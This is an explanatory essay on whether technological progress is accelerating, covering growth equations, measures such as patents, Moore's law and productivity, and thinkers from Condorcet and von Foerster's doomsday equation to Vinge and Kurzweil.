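# Futurists on accelerating technological progress: the consensus and its dissenters

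## What accelerating progress means and how it is measured

Accelerating change is the claim that technology improves at an increasing rate. Most people who write about the long-run future have accepted some version of it. A minority argues that progress was faster in the past or that it is nearing a limit. The dispute is older than the computer and is now largely about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the pace of research. It has been hard to settle partly because the two sides define acceleration differently and measure technology in different ways.

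### Rising levels and rising rates

Suppose an index of technology stands at 100. If it gains 2 points every year, each gain is a smaller percentage of the index than the last. If it gains 2 percent every year, the yearly gain grows from 2 points at first to 4 points once the index reaches 200, but the doubling time stays at about 35 years. If the percentage itself rises, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

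Here, "acceleration" means only a rising percentage growth rate. Steady 2 percent growth also accelerates in the physical sense, since the absolute gain increases each year. But by that definition an economy that grew by 1 percent a year forever would be accelerating, and almost no one would dispute that progress is accelerating. Even specialists use the term loosely. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed both exponential growth, which has a constant percentage rate, and faster-than-exponential growth under "accelerating change". Many popular claims that technology is accelerating "exponentially" describe a steady percentage rate.

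### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

One equation from Sandberg's review covers two of the curves that matter. Let x be the level of technology, and suppose that existing technology helps people to produce more of it:

dx/dt = g · x^φ

The left side is the speed of improvement, g is a constant, and φ (phi) expresses how strongly past progress feeds further progress. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential, and x₀ is the starting level:

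x(t) = x₀ · e^(gt)

If φ is greater than 1, the percentage rate rises with the level, and growth is hyperbolic. For φ = 2 the solution is

x(t) = x₀ · T / (T − t), where T = 1 / (g · x₀)

Each doubling now takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and the formula reaches infinity at date T. If φ is less than 1, technology still improves, but at a falling percentage rate. Exponential growth therefore needs φ to be exactly 1. Some economists have ruled out higher values because infinite knowledge is impossible. Sandberg replied that a hyperbolic formula can still describe the present well and fail later, when some factor it leaves out becomes dominant.

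The logistic curve, or S-curve, adds a ceiling K:

dx/dt = r · x · (1 − x/K), which gives x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) · e^(−rt))

Far below the ceiling K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential with rate r. The gain in points is largest at half of K, but the percentage growth rate falls from the start, so a logistic curve never accelerates in the strict sense, even on its steep early stretch.

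These curves are easy to confuse. Three indices could all stand at 100 in year 0 and 150 in year 20, even though one is hyperbolic and reaches infinity in year 60, one grows by about 2 percent a year, and one is logistic with a ceiling of 300.

| Year | Hyperbolic | Exponential | Logistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 120 | 122 | 124 |
| 20 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 30 | 200 | 184 | 176 |
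| 40 | 300 | 225 | 200 |
| 50 | 600 | 276 | 222 |
| 60 | infinite | 338 | 240 |

For twenty years the indices stay within 4 percent of one another, a gap that errors in historical data could easily hide. Thirty years later the hyperbolic index is more than twice the exponential one.

Real records pose the same problem. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, analysed six series on data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the best performance at each date and rejected a constant exponential rate for all six, because doubling times had shrunk. They could not tell which faster curve was right, because a hyperbola, two exponentials joined at a break, and a double exponential all fitted well. These curves ran close together over the data but separated enormously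 afterwards, and the estimated dates at which growth would become infinite had margins of error too wide to be useful. A double exponential's growth rate itself grows exponentially, but the curve never reaches infinity, so acceleration need not lead to a singularity in the mathematical sense.

### What people measure

The simplest method is to count inventions or patents. The United States granted 68,405 patents for inventions in 1966, according to the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's *U.S. Patent Activity*. The National Law Review's *Millions of U.S. Patents, Follow-Up Re* gives 111,984 for 1997 and 253,155 for 2012. Grants therefore grew by about 1.6 percent a year from 1966 to 1997 and 5.6 percent a year from 1997 to 2012, which looks like acceleration. But the result depends on the period measured. ITIF's *Technology Feels Like It’s Accelerating*, a sceptical essay from a Washington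 technology policy think tank, gives growth of only 3.8 percent a year between 2006 and 2015 and treats that as evidence against acceleration.

A raw count also gives a trivial patent the same weight as a great one. Weighting patents by how often later patents cite them only partly solves this. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, noted that Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent had 10 citations by 2018, while a five-year-old's 2002 patent on a method of swinging on a swing had 11. They instead compared the wording of more than nine million patents from 1840 to 2010. Their measure divides a patent's similarity to later patents by its similarity to those of the preceding five years, so an invention scores high if it was unlike its predecessors and others then followed it. They call the top tenth "breakthroughs". As a check,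 they scored about 250 famous inventions, which ranked on average at the 74th percentile, although pasteurization and Morse code were in the bottom fifth. When people in a field start patenting more of their work, as happened in software, the measure can still show a burst of influential ideas where there was none.

A performance curve tracks how well a technology does a particular job. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, he extended the line to 65,000 components by 1975, a doubling every year. He expected that rate to stay nearly constant, and in 1975 he lowered the forecast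 to a doubling every two years, so Moore's law was never a claim of acceleration in the strict sense. Chip makers later treated the law as a target, so the curve partly reflects their planning.

Steady rates of improvement seem to be common among single technologies. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites rates from 3.1 to 65 percent a year. A survey of earlier work in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) also found constant yearly rates over the long term, with temporary S-shaped stretches. These findings are compatible with the shrinking doubling times that Nagy and colleagues found, because their series run across successive technologies, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for computing, divides the same history into three periods, each with a constant doubling time. Performance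 per dollar doubled every seven years before the transistor, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that.

Later figures give no sign that doubling times kept shrinking after 1999. Grace (2017) tentatively found that the price of computing was falling more slowly than usual, and also that records of past trends disagreed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 improved in performance per dollar by 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then rose at a rate close to doubling every year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. These sources define performance differently, so the comparison is rough.

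Performance curves don't measure how useful the added performance is. ITIF's essay argues that a computer twice as fast is not twice as valuable, since it mostly does what the old one did. If every doubling of speed added the same amount of usefulness, exponential progress in chips would mean only linear progress for their users. The curves also omit the research effort required, which research productivity, the progress obtained per unit of effort, is meant to capture. ITIF quotes an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress can keep its pace despite falling research productivity if the number of researchers grows enough, as happened for decades in chips.

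Economists who want one measure for the whole economy usually use total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that output of American private businesses outside farming rose 2.6 percent in 2025, while labour and capital combined, weighted by their shares of costs, rose 1.7 percent. That leaves TFP growth of 0.8 percent after rounding. Since TFP growth is already a percentage rate, progress would be accelerating if that rate kept rising. The American rate has gone up and down, from 0.9 percent a year in the 1990s to 1.3 percent from 2000 to 2007, 0.6 percent from 2007 to 2019 and 1.0 percent from 2019 to 2025.

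TFP is a crude measure of technological change. The Bureau says it also reflects efficiency improvements, economies of scale and the movement of resources between uses, and its output figure omits government, nonprofit institutions and households. TFP also differs from labour productivity, or output per hour, which rises whenever workers get more equipment. *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026) puts American labour productivity growth in the 2010s at about 1.5 percent a year, roughly half the rate of 1995 to 2004. Growth has since recovered, but *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (Luck) cites labour productivity growth of about 2.5 percent over the year to early 2026, against 0.07 percent for a version of TFP that adjusts for how hard firms work their existing staff and machines. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High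 Productivity Growth?* (2026) applied the same statistical model to both measures and estimated the probability of a high-growth period at the end of 2025 at 57 percent using labour productivity and 21 percent using TFP. The two measures also diverged in the mid-1990s, shortly before it became clear that a real boom was under way.

Whether innovation seems to have sped up or slowed over several decades can depend on whether researchers measure it by patents or by productivity. The breakthrough index of Kelly and colleagues shows a wave of innovation after 1980, driven by computers and communications, as well as earlier waves in the late nineteenth century and the 1920s and 1930s. The economist Robert Gordon saw slow productivity growth over much of the period after 1980 and concluded that innovation had weakened. Kelly and colleagues agree with Gordon that productivity growth has slowed but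 disagree with him about innovation, according to Poets&Quants (2019), a news site on business schools. Both sets of figures could be right, because inventors may produce many influential ideas in one part of the economy while total output grows slowly, if those ideas affect few industries or take decades to spread.

AI capability is even harder to measure. Researchers often score systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. No score can pass 100 percent, so results on any one benchmark tend to flatten out even if the underlying ability keeps growing. Evaluators also estimate the longest task a system can complete, measured by the hours a skilled human would need. This measure has no upper limit, but the result depends on which tasks they choose. Impressions are also unreliable. Sandberg describes a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence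 improves at a constant rate. People distinguish poorly between levels of intelligence far below their own, so they notice almost nothing for years, and then the machine seems to leap ahead as it passes through the human range.

### Who the futurists are

A futurist is anyone who mainly studies or forecasts the long-run future. The word covers several communities that do not read each other much. Academic futures studies took shape in the 1960s. Its practitioners mostly compare alternative futures and distrust single predictions, so for many of them the work does not depend on a law of acceleration. Singularity circles formed around the idea of a point at which change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee, usually because of greater-than-human intelligence. Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in their writing. One, which Sandberg attributes to the forecaster Theodore Modis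 among others, is the midpoint of an S-curve, after which change slows.

The progress movement, a loose network of writers and economists, studies why technology advances and how to speed it up. Many of its members think progress has been disappointing since about 1970. AI forecasters estimate when machines will gain particular abilities and what would follow. According to AISafety.info, people who work on AI alignment now seldom use the word "singularity". The narrower term "intelligence explosion" refers to a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Economists supply much of the data and many of the dissenters, though few would call themselves futurists.

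People who speak of a consensus among these groups have mostly meant a shared assumption, seldom a counted majority. ITIF's essay describes commentators who begin by treating the accelerating pace of change as universally accepted, and quotes the futurist Alvin Toffler, who in 1970 appealed to "a growing body of reputable opinion". *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, from MIRI, a research institute on AI safety, collects similar statements, such as the claim in the book *The Second Machine Age* that technical progress in general is improving exponentially. Critics chose many of these quotations, so they are good evidence that the assumption was common, but not of how common it was. Systematic surveys came later and asked mainly about AI.

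### Slower than before, or close to a limit

Dissent comes in a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that progress is slower than it was in some earlier period. ITIF's essay supports this with the growth of American motor vehicle production from 4,192 in 1900 to 3.6 million in 1923. That example alone is not very persuasive, since almost any successful new industry grows fast from a tiny base, and an enthusiast could cite smartphones in the same way. The productivity figures are better evidence because they cover far more of the economy. Someone who holds the weak view can still expect progress to speed up again.

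The strong form is that technology is approaching a ceiling. In the version Sandberg sets out, the universe contains a finite number of useful facts, each discovery makes the next one harder to find, and knowledge follows a logistic curve that levels off at everything that can be known. A related argument is that limited resources rule out endless exponential growth in anything that needs matter or energy, because even a civilization spreading through space at the speed of light would reach a volume that grows only as the cube of time. This is hard to dispute but has little bearing on the present century, and Sandberg doubts that it limits knowledge or culture in the same way.

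A slowdown supports the weak view directly but the strong view only a little, because a growth rate that has fallen may settle at a lower level or recover, as American TFP growth partly did after 2019. To defend the strong view, a dissenter has to estimate the ceiling, which early data hardly constrain. In the table above, the first twenty years are almost the same with a ceiling of 300 as with no ceiling. The futures researchers who fitted S-curves in the 2000s faced this difficulty.

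## Before 1980: early claims of acceleration and early forecasts of a slowdown

The claim that progress accelerates is much older than any good data for testing it. The earliest clear statements date from the eighteenth century. The first rough measurements came in about 1900, and a serious attempt to fit an equation followed in 1960. Forecasts that growth must level off are about as old as claims of acceleration, and some came from the same people.

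### Condorcet and Henry Adams

Nicolas de Condorcet, a French mathematician and revolutionary, wrote *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* while in hiding during the Terror, and died in prison in 1794. He divided history into ten epochs, the last of them in the future. Condorcet's *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man* begins with the premise that if experience allows people to foresee natural events with considerable probability, they can also sketch mankind's future from its past. Most later futurists shared this premise.

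Condorcet's reason for expecting acceleration was a feedback loop, in which better science improves education and better-educated people improve science. Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, credits him with a mathematical model of it, based on his jury theorem of 1785. Suppose that n people, where n is odd, vote independently on whether a statement is true, and that each is right with probability p. The majority is right with probability

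P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over every k greater than n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. If p is 0.6, one person is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 about 75 percent, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 percent. In Prasad's reading, a larger and better-taught population makes better judgements, and these improve teaching and health, which raises p and n.

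The theorem supports acceleration less than Prasad suggests. The probability that the majority is right cannot exceed 1, so extra voters add less and less, as on the upper part of an S-curve. If each voter is right less than half the time, a larger crowd is more likely to be wrong. The theorem also applies to judging a given statement, not to thinking of a new one. The case for acceleration therefore rests on the feedback, for which Condorcet had historical examples but no measurements. One example was that an ordinary student leaving school in the 1790s could know more mathematics than Isaac Newton had. Condorcet planned to put the proofs in a longer work but died before writing it. In a passage reprinted as *Progress, Guaranteed*, he also asked whether population growth might eventually ruin progress. Thomas Malthus built his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) around that danger,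 partly in reply to Condorcet.

In *A Law of Acceleration*, the American historian Henry Adams (1904) tried to use coal to measure the acceleration. He estimated that the useful power the world got from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because a ton yielded three or four times as much power by 1900. As a check, he took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905 and halved it every ten years, which gave 234 horsepower for 1835, a figure he considered accurate enough.

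A fixed ten-year doubling is exponential growth of about 7 percent a year, so Adams had found no increase in the growth rate within the nineteenth century. He found acceleration only by comparing that century with earlier ones, for which he had no figures. He suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and said the exact period mattered little once one admitted the acceleration, but the acceleration was what he needed to establish. Adams also recalled that scientists in the 1850s had taken for granted that the pace could not last. If he remembered correctly, twentieth-century dissenters held what had once been the usual view.

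Five years later, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Adams (1909) tried to calculate when the process would end. He supposed that human thought passes through phases, each lasting the square root of the previous one's length in years. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, would lead to an electric phase of about 17.5 years and then an "ethereal" phase of about four, so thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come in about 2025. Adams thought that a long stationary period might follow, like the one the philosopher John Stuart Mill had foreseen, or a change as complete as that of water into vapour.

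The dates are meaningless because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60, so calculating in months gives an electric phase of five years. Calculating in decades gives about 55 years.

### Fuller and Toffler

In *Nine Chains to the Moon* (1938), the American designer Buckminster Fuller coined the word "ephemeralization" for technology's tendency to do more with less material and energy. In 1946 he published a chart of the discovery dates of the chemical elements, and treated its steepening curve as evidence that knowledge was growing ever faster. But there are only about ninety natural elements, so their discovery had to end even if science kept advancing. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price later used the same discoveries to illustrate S-curves. Discoveries slowed after the early nineteenth century, as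 chemists exhausted their existing methods, and picked up when new techniques arrived from physics.

Alvin Toffler, an American journalist, brought the idea to a mass audience in *Future Shock* (1970). The title is his term for the stress people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. To show the pace of change, Toffler divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years. People spent some 650 of them in caves, had writing for only the last 70 and saw print only in the last six. Most of the goods in daily use dated from the 800th. He made a similar argument about the speed of travel. Camel caravans travelled at 8 miles an hour, steam locomotives reached 100 by the 1880s, aircraft reached 400 by 1938, and space capsules reached 18,000 in the 1960s.

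Toffler's series on speed compares ordinary transport with a vehicle that had carried a few dozen people. Airliners today fly no faster than the jets of 1970, so a reader who had extrapolated his figures to ordinary travel would have been badly wrong. The book's main claim, that rapid change harms people, does not require change to be accelerating.

### From von Neumann's singularity to Good's intelligence explosion

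The word "singularity" entered the discussion in 1958 through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's tribute to John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching a singularity in history beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, for instance by becoming infinite. Ulam gave no measurement, date or mechanism, and it is unclear how literally von Neumann meant the mathematical term.

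I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, proposed a mechanism for acceleration in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one than people could. In Prasad's summary, each generation could then build a smarter successor, quickly and indefinitely. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided they could keep it under control.

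Good's premises make it plausible that the second machine would be better than the first, but they do not show that improvement would continue indefinitely, because they do not fix the size of the later steps or the time between them. If each gain were half the size of the previous one, the total would never reach twice the first gain. In Sandberg's equation, an explosion requires φ to be greater than 1, and Good had no data on φ for machines that design machines. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen. Most current arguments for acceleration, including the growth models that economists have built around AI since 2019, still rely on the feedback Good described.

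### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" by Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They measured population, but their argument was about technology. Among fruit flies in a bottle, crowding slows growth, and numbers follow a logistic curve. People can communicate, and von Foerster and his students assumed that a larger population would cooperate more effectively against nature and so solve its problems better. The growth rate per person should then rise with the number of people, N:

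growth rate = a₀ · N^(1/k), and therefore dN/dt = a₀ · N^(1 + 1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants. It follows that N^(−1/k) falls by the same amount, a₀/k, every year. A quantity that falls in a straight line reaches zero at a definite date, t₀, and at that date N is infinite:

N(t) = K / (t₀ − t)^k

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the curve to all but the last. They obtained

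- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

Since k is almost 1, the exponent 1 + 1/k is almost 2, the hyperbolic case worked out in the previous section. Roughly, world population equals 179 billion divided by the number of years left until doomsday, and each doubling takes half the remaining time. The curve typically missed the historical estimates by about 7 percent. For the middle of 1960 it gives 2.8 billion people, while the true figure was roughly 3 billion according to *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), so the curve fit 1960 about as well as it fit earlier years.

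The authors calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Extended into the past, the formula puts a first solitary human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

#### The joke and the serious argument

The exact day was a joke. The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but with an error of plus or minus five and a half years, doomsday could have come at any time from 2021 to 2032. *Science*'s retrospective, quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), repeats a contemporary newspaper report that von Foerster looked near the middle of this range and found a convenient Friday the 13th, which was also his birthday.

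Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population either. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he used the equation to warn that a population growing at an accelerating rate must eventually get into trouble. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, likewise remembers it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) as a tongue-in-cheek call to act before finite resources forced people to. The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate. One suggested measure was a heavy tax on families with more than two children.

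The historian MacEachern (2026) studied von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* but could not establish whether von Foerster had voluntary birth control or coercion in mind. Von Foerster stayed in character so well that he too became confused, and he wrote a withering reply to a letter in *Science* before learning that the letter was a joke.

He was serious in rejecting Malthus's fear of famine. He and his coauthors argued that technology had kept food supplies in step with population for more than 100 generations and would do so for at least three more. This led to their best-known line, that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but be "squeezed to death". The forecast about food was fairly accurate. DeGeurin (2026) notes in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that human ingenuity has kept the world mostly fed.

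#### How long the fit lasted

Demographers objected at once. One pointed out that a population cannot double in less time than a pregnancy takes, and the public health expert Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record for how quickly events discredited it. Events did not discredit it as quickly as Dorn predicted. According to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), conventional forecasts in the 1960s and 1970s were repeatedly too low, and the hyperbola did better. In 1987, *Science* published Stuart Umpleby's article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which appears in *Papers on World Population*, his list of publications in the dispute.

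The figures below come from putting the middle of each year into the fitted formula. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) gives the population figures for 1974 and 2022, and *World population* (StatisticsTimes, 2026) gives a United Nations estimate for 2025.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8.0 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

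Accounts differ on when the formula failed, partly because they use different criteria. MacEachern's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) puts it at about 1993, when population began to fall behind the forecast. TechSpot says that the formula tracked population closely only until the late 1970s. Population first ran ahead of the curve, then grew more slowly than the formula required, so the curve caught up and the two briefly matched almost exactly in the early 1990s, partly by coincidence.

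The problem was visible much earlier in growth rates. The percentage growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper appeared (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). The formula required the population to double in about 26 years from 1974, but it took 48, exactly as long as the previous doubling. By 2026 the population was growing by only 0.83 percent a year, according to StatisticsTimes. A forecaster who had watched the doubling time instead of the total could have dropped the hyperbola by the 1980s.

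The forecast failed mainly because people had fewer children. Women had about five on average in 1960 and now have 2.2, according to Hart. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families. The birth rate has roughly halved, as the paper recommended, though no one built a worldwide "peoplo-stat" to lower it. On 13 November 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people.

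*The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) casts doubt on the idea that a single law covers two thousand years. It fits data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that growth was exponential and very slow for a long period, then gradually sped up, and became truly hyperbolic only from about 1700. Yakovenko links the hyperbolic period to fossil fuels. The data depart from the hyperbola in the twenty-first century, and his replacement curve has a population peak in 2030 instead of a singularity. This forecast also depends heavily on the chosen curve. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026), which combines projections for individual countries, puts the peak in 2092.

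Von Foerster assumed that more people produce better technology, that better technology raises living standards, and that higher living standards lead to faster population growth. The last assumption proved wrong, as richer countries had smaller families. The first could still be true, and later growth models keep it but use the number of researchers, human or artificial, in place of population.

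### Price and Stent on the limits of science

Derek de Solla Price, who taught at Yale, gave the most quantitative early argument for a slowdown, in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He counted journals, papers and scientists, and found that since the seventeenth century most such measures had doubled about every 15 years. This is fast growth at a constant rate, and Price showed how easily it can look like something new. People liked to say that seven out of eight scientists who had ever lived were alive at that moment. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and a career lasts 45, three doublings fit into a career, and the share still at work is always about

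1 − 1/2³ = 7/8

So the remark would have been about as true in 1760 as in 1960. Steady exponential growth can create much of the impression of living in an exceptional age.

Price then argued that this growth could not continue. Science had already grown about 100,000-fold. Another hundredfold increase would take about a century at the same rate and would leave two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. Because science was growing much faster than population or the economy, he argued that its growth had to slow, and he expected it to follow a logistic curve. He thought growth might fluctuate near the ceiling instead of levelling off smoothly, or a new technique might start another S-curve, as had happened with the discovery of chemical elements.

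Price's ceiling on the number of human scientists is hard to fault, but progress also depends on what each scientist can achieve. Price suspected that this was falling, because he estimated that important discoveries doubled only every 20 years, more slowly than the literature. But better instruments could raise it, and machines able to do research would remove the limit set by the number of people. The ceiling is therefore a good reason to expect slower growth in the scientific workforce, but a weaker reason to expect an end to discovery.

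Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, expected progress to end. In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), he drew on Henry Adams and argued that acceleration made an early end more likely, because the faster science moves, the sooner it runs out of things to find. He thought progress might stop within a generation or two.

Stent argued, in part, that many fields have a limited subject. Geographers finished mapping the continents, and biologists, having just worked out the genetic code, had only a few great questions left, such as the origin of life, the development of the embryo and the working of the brain. Physics might have no such limit, but its experiments were becoming more expensive and its results more remote from anything people cared about. Stent also believed that progress depends on a drive for power over the world, which hardship produces and security weakens. He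 saw the young dropouts of the 1960s as an early sign that this drive was weakening, and expected a comfortable, leisured society that had lost interest in progress.

Developments in Stent's own field soon weakened the first argument. In 1973 biologists learned to cut and recombine DNA, and the knowledge he had thought nearly complete became the basis of a new industry. A finite set of basic facts can have a vast number of uses, so a technology can keep advancing after the science behind it is complete. The psychological argument is harder to test. The rise in American patent grants since the 1960s is weak evidence against a general loss of ambition. Productivity growth in rich countries did slow soon after Stent wrote, but economists have mostly looked for causes other than a loss of ambition.

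### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Specific predictions are easier to check than general arguments of this kind. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. The list included home computers, pocket telephones and satellite broadcasts direct to the home, but also programmed dreams, individual flying platforms and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

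In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us about the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright checked the list and judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time. About 80 percent of those in computing and communications had, but the share was below half in every other field.

Albright attributed the difference to sustained trends in the underlying technology. The cost of computing had been falling steadily, so a forecaster could estimate when a given amount would be affordable and then ask what people would do with it. Cheaper chips also made many products possible at once, whereas an artificial moon or a programmed dream needed its own breakthrough and then someone willing to pay for it. Kahn and Wiener could foresee the home computer because progress in chips was regular, and they could have done so whether or not the rate of progress was rising. Ray Kurzweil later relied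 on the same trend for many of his forecasts. Kahn and Wiener were too optimistic about technology as a whole, since they had called all one hundred innovations very likely.

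## 1983 to 2005: Vinge, Kurzweil and the spread of a consensus

Kahn and Wiener had used the falling cost of computing to forecast products. In the 1980s and 1990s a few writers used it to forecast machines as intelligent as people, and then to argue that technology as a whole was accelerating. By 2005 a small international community took this acceleration for granted but disagreed about its cause.

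### Moravec's longer curve

Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, which date from about 1958. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, plotted the computing power per dollar of machines going back to the mechanical calculators of about 1900. It had risen steeply throughout, across several changes of technology, so the trend did not seem to depend on silicon chips.

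Moravec also had to estimate the brain's computing power to predict when intelligent machines would arrive. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he started with the retina, which detects edges and motion much as computer vision programs do. He estimated that a computer would need 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to match it. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s.

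The rest of the brain may not work like the retina, but exponential growth makes an error in the estimate less serious. If the true figure were a hundred times higher, hardware would need fewer than seven more doublings, or about 7 to 13 years at the rates of the time. Moravec's assumption about software matters more. He argued that AI programs improve as fast as researchers get better hardware. If so, the hardware date would be a fair guide to when AI would arrive. The success of neural networks after 2012, which depended on cheap graphics processors, partly supports him.

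### Vinge and greater-than-human intelligence

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, revived the word "singularity" in a 1983 article for the magazine *Omni*. Ten years later Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, set out the full argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence in one of four ways:

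- computers that are conscious and more intelligent than people
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

All but the last depend on better hardware, so Vinge estimated a date from the hardware trend, citing Moravec. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

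Vinge based his expectation of acceleration on an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. More intelligent minds would be faster still, and could design better minds in even less time, as Good had argued in 1965. Vinge added that people could not foresee what would come next, because their models of the future would no longer apply.

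The smooth improvement in computer hardware helps to date this event but is not the reason for it. Uneven progress would change Vinge's date but not his argument. If hardware improved smoothly without producing anything more intelligent than people, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity never came. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. People would have very powerful machines and perhaps a golden age, but progress would end. Vinge noted that Gunther Stent had predicted a similar future, and that Stent had said greater-than-human intelligence would upset his forecast. Vinge returned to this possibility in a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, though he still thought a singularity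 plausible in the fairly near future.

One weakness of the argument is that it treats thinking as the main limit on progress. A faster mind speeds progress less where experiments or construction take most of the time.

### The law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had worked on speech recognition, based his argument on the exponential curve of technological progress. Kurzweil (2001) began *The Law of Accelerating Returns* by arguing that people often mistakenly expect the next few decades to bring change at the pace they have recently known, because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. When critics first saw how slowly laboratories could read the human genome, they said the project would take thousands of years, but it took about fifteen because the technology kept improving.

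The law itself has four steps.

1. Progress feeds on itself. Engineers use existing computers to design better ones, so each generation of tools speeds up work on the next.
2. Each technology follows an S-curve. Engineers improved vacuum tubes until they could no longer make them smaller or cheaper.
3. A new technology takes over as the old one reaches its limit. Kurzweil counted five in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest and three-dimensional circuits to come next.
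4. The overall rate of progress doubles about every ten years, and the doubling time itself gets shorter, because success attracts more money.

Doubling every ten years is steady exponential growth, as in Henry Adams's figures for coal. Only the shrinking doubling time amounts to acceleration in the strict sense, and Kurzweil offered a small model to explain it. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that people gain knowledge in proportion to the computing power available:

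V = c₁ · W and dW/dt = c₂ · V

The solution is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then let spending on computing, N, grow exponentially as well, at rate r, so that the second equation became dW/dt = c₂ · N · V. With N₀ as initial spending and W₀ as initial knowledge, this gives

W(t) = W₀ · exp[(c₁c₂N₀/r) · (e^(rt) − 1)]

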